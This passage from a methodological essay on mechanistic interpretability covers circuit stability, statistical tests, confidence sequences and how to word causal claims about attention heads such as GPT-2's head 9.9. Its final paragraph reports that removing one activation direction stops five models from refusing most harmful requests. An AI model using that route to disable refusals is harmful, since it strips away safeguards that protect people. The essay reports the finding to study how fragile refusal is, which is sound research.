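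Méloux and colleagues used bootstrapping to measure the consequences. They drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on each. The resulting circuits had an average overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.561 across the models and tasks tested, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under bootstrapping is at least 0.8. Two circuits with ten connections each would meet this standard if they shared nine (9/11, or 0.82), but not if they shared eight (8/12, or 0.67).

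Low overlap can have causes other than sampling error. When Méloux and colleagues varied the search settings for the indirect object task in a Llama model with a billion parameters, the circuits they found had between 3 and 12 connections and sometimes overlapped very little. But each circuit disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the low overlap isn't good evidence that accurate circuits are unstable.

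### Testing a circuit against chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned common expectations about circuits into statistical tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. With the tolerance Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit fails if there is good evidence that this share lies outside 40–60%.
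- **Independence:** after the circuit is ablated, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

The indirect object circuit failed all three tests, whereas two circuits that researchers had built into small transformers passed them all. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the indirect object circuit's connections without making it much less faithful. Wang and colleagues' own minimality check, which used a 1% threshold, was less demanding.

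Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. The null hypothesis in both tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a bad circuit can pass if there are too few prompts. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

One test compares a circuit with random circuits of a given size. The circuit passes if there is strong evidence that it is more faithful than at least 90% of all such circuits. With a sample of 100 random circuits and a 5% error rate, it has to beat at least 96. A circuit that is more faithful than exactly 90% of all such circuits would beat 96 or more of the sample only 2.4% of the time. It would beat 95 or more 5.8% of the time, so a threshold of 95 would exceed the 5% error rate.

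The indirect object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This shows that Wang and colleagues' choice of heads wasn't arbitrary, but the test is easier to pass than it sounds, because a random circuit that size will probably lack at least one connection the task depends on.

### Correcting for a search over 144 heads

A similar comparison works for single heads, but it has to account for how the researcher found the head. Suppose a researcher ablates each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and tests each effect at the 5% level. If no head had a real effect, about seven would still appear significant by chance. Ranking the heads by effect size doesn't solve this, because one head will always have the largest effect, even if none has a real one.

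Consider an invented result for one head in layer 10:

1. On each of 100 prompts, the researcher ablates the head and records the fall in the logit difference. They then do the same for a random other head in layer 10 and subtract its effect.
2. The head's effect exceeds the random head's by 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.70 across prompts. The standard error is $0.70/\sqrt{100} = 0.07$.
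3. The average is 0.20/0.07 = 2.86 standard errors above zero. If the head were no more important than a random one, a result at least this high would occur about 0.2% of the time.
4. Because the researcher searched 144 heads, the threshold for each becomes 5%/144, or 0.035%. This adjustment is called the Bonferroni correction.

The head passes the uncorrected test easily but fails the corrected one. To pass, its average advantage would have to be about 0.24.

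Another option, which misses fewer real effects, is to choose the head using the first 100 prompts, then test only that head on 100 new prompts. The threshold returns to 5%, and a true advantage of 0.20 would pass about 89% of the time. Yin and Steinhardt similarly used 26 tasks to identify function-vector heads and 19 others to measure the effect of ablating them.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If 100 prompts come from only 15 templates and the effect varies mainly between templates, they provide much less information than 100 independent prompts would. Drawing the random heads from the same layer, as *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) does for larger sets of heads, prevents differences between layers from appearing as differences between heads.

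The correction would probably change nothing for head 9.9, whose direct effect stood out in Wang and colleagues' search. It matters more for heads near a cut-off, such as the weakest of the eight backup name movers.

### Checking the results while the experiment runs

The guarantee of an ordinary 95% confidence interval applies to a sample size fixed in advance. It doesn't hold if the researcher responds to the result above by adding prompts and retesting until the head passes, because each extra look at the data is another chance for a false positive.

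*Certified Interventional Fidelity* addresses this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, one for each sample size, with

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \geq 1 - \delta$$

The quantity being estimated, θ, is an average score between 0 and 1. Because all the intervals contain θ simultaneously with the stated probability, the researcher can check the result after every prompt and stop at any time.

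The simplest anytime interval divides the permitted error, δ, among the possible sample sizes and does not use the variation in scores. With 2,000 prompts and δ = 5%, it extends 0.070 either side of the average, compared with 0.030 for an interval that also does not use the variation but requires the sample size to be fixed in advance.

A second version does much better when the scores vary little. For each candidate average *m*, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that *m* is wrong:

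$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big)$$

Here $Y_t$ is the score on trial *t*, and $\lambda_t$ is a bet that depends only on earlier trials. If *m* is the true average, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The researcher therefore rules out every *m* for which the gambler has reached 20.

The paper applies both methods to the indirect object task, using circuits of 3 to 13 heads. Restoring a circuit's clean activations recovered 96–97% of the clean behaviour on average. For the 13-head circuit, the betting method certified a recovery of at least 90% after 102 prompts, while the simpler method needed 1,875. For a circuit of three name mover heads, the betting method needed 110.

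These certificates apply only to the average recovery, not to what the heads do. As with any restored activation, a high recovery for the name movers doesn't show that they solve the task alone. The recovery score also counts values above 1 as 1 and values below 0 as 0, which hides patches that overshoot or make the result worse.

If a researcher searches several components, the certificates need the same correction for multiple comparisons as other tests. Dividing the permitted error rate by 144 makes the simplest ordinary confidence interval about 53% wider, so keeping the original width requires about 2.3 times as many prompts.

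Researchers may also want to oversample interventions that seem likely to break their claim. This helps find the limits of the claim's scope but biases the average recovery. Suppose 10% of the planned interventions are severe, with an average recovery of 0.2, and the rest have an average recovery of 0.9. The planned average is 0.83. If the researcher makes half of the trials severe, the unweighted average falls to 0.55. Weighting each trial by the planned frequency of its type divided by the actual frequency corrects this. The severe trials then have a weight of 0.2 and the others 1.8, which brings the average back to 0.83.

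## How to word and report the claim

The summary of a careful experiment can still overstate the result. "Head 9.9 copies names" is much shorter than a sentence that also gives the prompts, the replacement value and the rival explanations not yet ruled out. Two groups have tried to measure how often the wording in the field's papers goes beyond the evidence.

### Two audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and placed each claim on Pearl's ladder twice, once for the method behind it and once for its wording. For methods, they classed probing as association, and ablation and patching as intervention. For wording, they classed "predicts" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

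Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval 44–63%). Most of these were one rung too high, typically because a paper described a patching result in terms such as "the circuit". Another 12.4% of claims were two rungs too high, for example when a paper wrote "encodes" but its only evidence was a probe. Lack of space doesn't explain the gaps, since they were about as common in the body of the papers (52.9%) as in the abstracts (53.3%).

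Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations with some human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated the coding from fixed instructions. Their gap rates ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus 4.5's rate was only 42% the second time. All seven agreed on the rung of the wording for just 34% of claims. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.56, below the 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance as substantial agreement. Even 0.56 may overstate the reliability of the coding, because the models' training data probably overlap.

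The gap rate also depends on the coding rules. Coders counted "may encode" as "encodes", and they counted "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness even if the paper being coded allowed for other circuits elsewhere. Leaving out the gaps that rest only on such conventions lowers the rate to 47%. The word "encodes" is also classified as counterfactual in the coders' instructions but as only associational in the checklist for authors. A probing study that uses the word therefore overshoots by two rungs under the instructions and by none under the checklist. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

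In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. For patching, one such condition is that the patch doesn't work through a normally dormant pathway. One coder examined ten papers and found no section devoted to these assumptions, although six papers discussed them in part. The coder judged that five of the ten used a score such as faithfulness in place of the missing assumptions.

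In a second audit, two human coders checked 30 papers and also found no dedicated section. But they saw only each paper's title, abstract, research strand, venue and year. An abstract has no room for such a section, so this result was almost guaranteed and gives no information about the full texts. The ten-paper audit is better evidence, but Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately, so it can't show how common such sections are in the field.

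The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as using a score in place of an assumption, depending on how they settled the coders' disagreements.

Both audits suggest that loose wording is common, but neither measures its frequency precisely. Coders given the same instructions disagreed about what "encodes" asserts, so authors can't rely on the verb alone to convey what they mean.

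### Choosing the verb

For each of six common phrases, the table gives the minimum evidence required, based on the experiments in earlier sections, and the details to report.

| Phrase | Least evidence | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| is decodable from | A probe predicts the property on new prompts, and does better than on shuffled labels | The type of probe and the prompts; "we did not test whether the model uses it" |
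| affects | Changing the component changes the score more than the same change to matched random components does | The replacement value, the score, and whether later components could respond |
| mediates | A change to the input changes the output, and holding the component at its old value removes part of that change | Which input changed, and what share of the effect went through the component |
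| encodes | Swapping the component's value between prompts produces the predicted answers, including for new values, and control swaps don't | The variable, the place, and how the researcher found the subspace |
| computes | The result has its own causal effect after the component but not before it, and the output follows changes to the inputs as the rule predicts | What counts as an input, and how often the rule fails |
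| is the mechanism for | Evidence for every part and connection, signs that unedited runs use the same route, and tests that rule out rivals | The inputs covered and the rivals tested; otherwise "a mechanism" |

Joshi and colleagues put "affects" and "mediates" on one rung, and "encodes" and "computes" on another. The table separates the words in each pair because they need different experiments. A wire that carries a product encodes it in the sense used here, but doesn't compute it. "Performs", "copies" and "moves" belong with "computes", since each names an operation.

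Some authors use "encodes" for any information a probe can decode. This is acceptable if they define the term, but "is decodable from" needs no definition.

The name given to a component or operation can also claim more than the experiments show. Mechanistic Validity, a web project that sets out standards for claims about circuits, distinguishes the observable fact that head 9.9 raises the indirect object's logit from the theoretical label "name mover". Its *Verdicts* gives the example of a circuit that completes Python documentation. The circuit might track which variable goes with which argument, or it might copy from a fixed distance back. The patching results fit both explanations, so calling the operation "variable binding" assumes the first without a test to distinguish them.

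It helps to use verbs that describe the experiment where possible. "Replacing the head's output lowered the logit difference" remains true even if the researcher's explanation of what the head does is wrong.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu propose a disclosure norm modelled on econometrics, where a paper that makes a causal claim is expected to say early on what makes the effect identifiable. They don't require any particular theory of causation. Authors should do five things:

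1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

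They apply this to the indirect object circuit and list three assumptions: the circuit contains all the pathways that matter, patching doesn't activate parallel pathways, and the logit difference captures the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues had tested something close to the first assumption, and their search for damaging subsets gave evidence against it. The norm would have required the paper to connect that result to the causal claim, perhaps by calling the 26 heads a large part of the mechanism.

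The assumptions to list depend on the claim. The claim "Head 9.9 copies names" requires the assumption that the head's measured effect comes from the name it reads and not from some other difference between the prompts. The circuit doesn't have to be complete for this claim to hold, because other heads could copy names too. Narrowing a claim can therefore remove an assumption that would be hard to defend.

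Lin and Liu acknowledge that the new sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that the assumptions and tests have substance. They say papers without causal claims can avoid the requirement by using descriptive language. This exemption needs care because eight of the abstracts in their ten-paper audit made causal claims only implicitly, and a sentence such as "this head moves the name" is causal even if it doesn't use the word "causal".

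### Grading the evidence

Mechanistic Validity grades claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M" on five tiers, and each tier requires everything in the tiers below it.

| Tier | Main evidence added |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined component, a prediction that could fail, and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation does more damage than ablating a random set of the same size, and the effect is large enough to matter |
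| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism reproduces the behaviour with little else running, unrelated behaviours suffer much less from its removal, and the results are repeatable |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result extends to new kinds of prompt or other model sizes |
| Validated (within scope) | The function of every part is known, a new quantitative prediction has come true, and tests have found where the mechanism stops working |

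The weakest kind of evidence limits a claim's tier, so a large causal effect can't make up for an unreliable measurement. Two other verdicts are separate from the tiers. A claim is "underdetermined" if the evidence fits several explanations about equally well, and "disconfirmed" if a specific prediction fails or the effect turns out to be an artefact.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the indirect object circuit rates it "causally suggestive, approaching mechanistically supported". It lists missing evidence, including tests on unrelated tasks, confidence intervals for the 87% faithfulness score, and the exclusion of alternative circuits. These criticisms are reasonable, but the case study also treats the link from the duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads as an inference from the order of the layers, although Wang and colleagues tested it by patching.

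The tiers fit circuits better than single heads. No single head in GPT-2 small is enough to transfer the answer, so head 9.9 cannot reach the third tier if the claim is about the model's final choice, however strong the evidence that the head copies. Testing a single head for sufficiency makes sense only if the claim names a smaller behaviour, such as raising the logit of the attended name.

Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* (2026) does use head 9.9 as an example, and matches four bodies of evidence to the strongest wording each allows:

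| Evidence | Strongest wording allowed |
|---|---|
| Ablation shows necessity | The head is causally necessary for the task |
| The above, and weights that look like copying | The head implements a copying operation, as a claim about its weights and activations |
| The above, and successful interchange interventions with a stated causal model | The head implements the name-moving step of the algorithm |
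| The above, and behavioural evidence from other architectures | The head solves part of the indirect object problem |

The first two rows show how a second kind of evidence can justify a more specific verb. The wording in the third row is too strong, because an interchange intervention can succeed on a component that only carries the result as well as on the one that computes it. The evidence added in the fourth row doesn't support the claim, because the behaviour of another architecture doesn't show what head 9.9 does in GPT-2 small. Even "necessary" needs a qualifier here, because removing the head does little harm when later heads can compensate.

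The Mechanistic Validity project's pages also disagree with each other. *The Five Validity Types* places "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported" and states that no published paper has reached the top tier. *Case Studies* places two claims in that tier, one of them the account of modular addition in a small transformer. *Verdict Tier 3* contains a sample verdict in which the three name movers recover 87% of the behaviour, but that figure is for the whole 26-head circuit. A tier label is therefore no substitute for the evidence behind it, and a verdict should identify the components that produced each number.

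The disclosure norm and the tiers have different requirements. A paper with one ablation can fully satisfy Lin and Liu's norm by stating its assumptions and what would count against them, but it can't rise above the second tier. A paper could collect most of the evidence for the third tier without discussing dormant pathways, which the norm requires it to consider. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* gives a more concrete list of what to report for a single ablation: the method, the effect with a confidence interval, the effect of ablating a random set, the full model's score, and whether anyone has tested sufficiency or specificity.

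Neither scheme strongly emphasizes naming alternative explanations early. The tiers require tests of alternatives only at the top tier, although a claim can be underdetermined at any stage if two explanations are equally good. Joshi and colleagues' checklist is better on this point because it includes a line for the alternatives that remain.

Other proposals address how researchers arrive at a claim. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes an automated audit of claims to have found a minimal circuit. A toy explanation of the indirect object task met most of the audit's criteria, but failed because nobody had repeated the search from several starting points or explored what happens when two connections tie for removal. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction before generating the test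 data, so that they cannot adjust the claim to fit the result, and then check it on models they have not yet examined.

### Three versions of the name mover claim

The original sentence, "head 9.9 copies the indirect object's name to the output", can be rewritten at three strengths:

- **Contributes:** On sentences from Wang and colleagues' templates, head 9.9's output at the last token contributes directly to GPT-2 small's preference for the indirect object over the subject.
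- **Has the weights of a copier:** On the same sentences, head 9.9 makes this contribution while attending mainly to the indirect object, and its weights would turn an attended name into a higher logit for that name.
- **Copies:** On the same sentences, with its attention held fixed, head 9.9 raises the logit of whichever name it reads at the attended position, and this shifts the model's preference towards that name.

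A full report of each version would contain the following:

| | Contributes | Has the weights of a copier | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Head 9.9's output at the last token | The same output, and the head's weights | The same output, with attention fixed |
| Operation | None claimed | Name in, higher logit for that name out, calculated from the weights | The same operation, observed in a forward pass |
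| Prompts | 15 templates, 100 one-token first names | The same | The same, plus names held back for the test |
| Intervention | Path patching from a three-name prompt, with other heads frozen and MLPs recomputing | The same; no intervention on the operation itself | Replace the value vector at "Mary" with one from the same sentence about Alice |
| Metric | Logit difference | Logit difference, and how often the attended name is among the top five tokens | The head's contribution to each name's logit, and the model's preference once later parts respond |
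| Effect size | A large drop, possibly about 1.2 out of 3.56 | The same drop; over 95% of names in the top five | Not yet measured: Alice's gain and Mary's loss, with confidence intervals |
| Controls | The same patch on every other head | An average head, which scores under 20% | A value vector from another sentence about Mary; the same swap in other layer 9 heads |
| Untested rivals | Copying, relaying, or a boost to all names alongside either | Relaying an answer in real runs; an added boost to all names | An added boost to all names; a pathway that only the edited activations open |

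A claim about a component's effect should name the intervention, because the measured effect can depend on it. The case study in Mechanistic Validity reports that removing head 9.9 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.2. Yet removing all three name movers lowers it by only 5%, or about 0.18, if later heads can respond. The 1.2 figure makes sense only as something close to a direct effect, so anyone quoting it should first confirm how it was measured.

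Faithfulness scores also need careful wording because they depend on the test used. Variengien, one of the researchers who found the circuit, compared its 87% score with results from causal scrubbing. He thinks the two differ partly because replacing activations with those from other prompts does more damage than replacing them with averages. The original test also let the name movers receive correct signals from the induction heads, which causal scrubbing removes.

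Wang and colleagues' published evidence supports the second version. Supporting the third requires the experiment with fixed attention. If Mary's logit stayed high after the swap, the third version would be false, but the first would still hold.

None of the three calls head 9.9 "the" name mover, because heads 9.6 and 10.0 appear to do the same job. Once a paper has given the full statement, it can safely use "name mover" as an abbreviation.

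### When a weaker claim is enough

All this work may be unnecessary if the goal is a useful tool. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for what they call pragmatic interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose proxy tasks where success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge progress by results on those tasks. Internal measures, such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations, and a complete account of the mechanism would then matter much less.

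ROME can change a model's facts even though causal tracing is a poor guide to where its edits work best. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model after its mechanistic interpretation has failed. Practical tests can also reveal weaknesses that internal scores don't. In one benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, which tested control over the language a model answers in, directions calculated from the model's raw activations scored 84.5, while those calculated from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only reason for the difference.

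Joshi and colleagues reply that a method that succeeds on a proxy task may still fail on the real one, because two explanations of a model's internals can both predict success on the proxy but predict different results on the real task. They cite probes on autoencoder features that failed when the data changed, and model edits that stopped working when the prompt was paraphrased. In their view, a researcher needs evidence that rules out the explanations that predict the method will fail outside the proxy.

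If researchers can sample the conditions in which they will use a probe, testing it there is more direct than reasoning from its mechanism. A mechanistic account can also fail to transfer to those conditions, particularly if it is based on as few as 15 templates. A mechanistic account is most valuable when the important cases can't be sampled in advance, as with jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

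How much evidence is enough therefore depends on how the claim will be used. Researchers choosing which heads to study next need only enough evidence to say "affects", because a false lead wastes only some time. For a monitor that flags harmful requests, evidence for "is decodable from" is enough, provided its developers test it on the kind of traffic it will receive. Joshi and colleagues single out a paper on such probes by Kramár and colleagues as an example of careful wording, because it reports how well the probes perform and makes no claim about what the model computes.

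A claim to control a model needs more evidence, of a different kind. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the claim most strongly supported when the method has been compared with others under matched conditions and tested for robustness, side effects and whether the change lasts. A researcher could provide all of this evidence without knowing why the intervention works.

Whether an experiment provides enough evidence depends on the decision it informs. He and colleagues found that removing one direction stops five models from refusing most harmful requests. This is enough evidence to warn developers that refusal in these models is fragile, but not enough to promise that protecting this direction would keep refusal intact.
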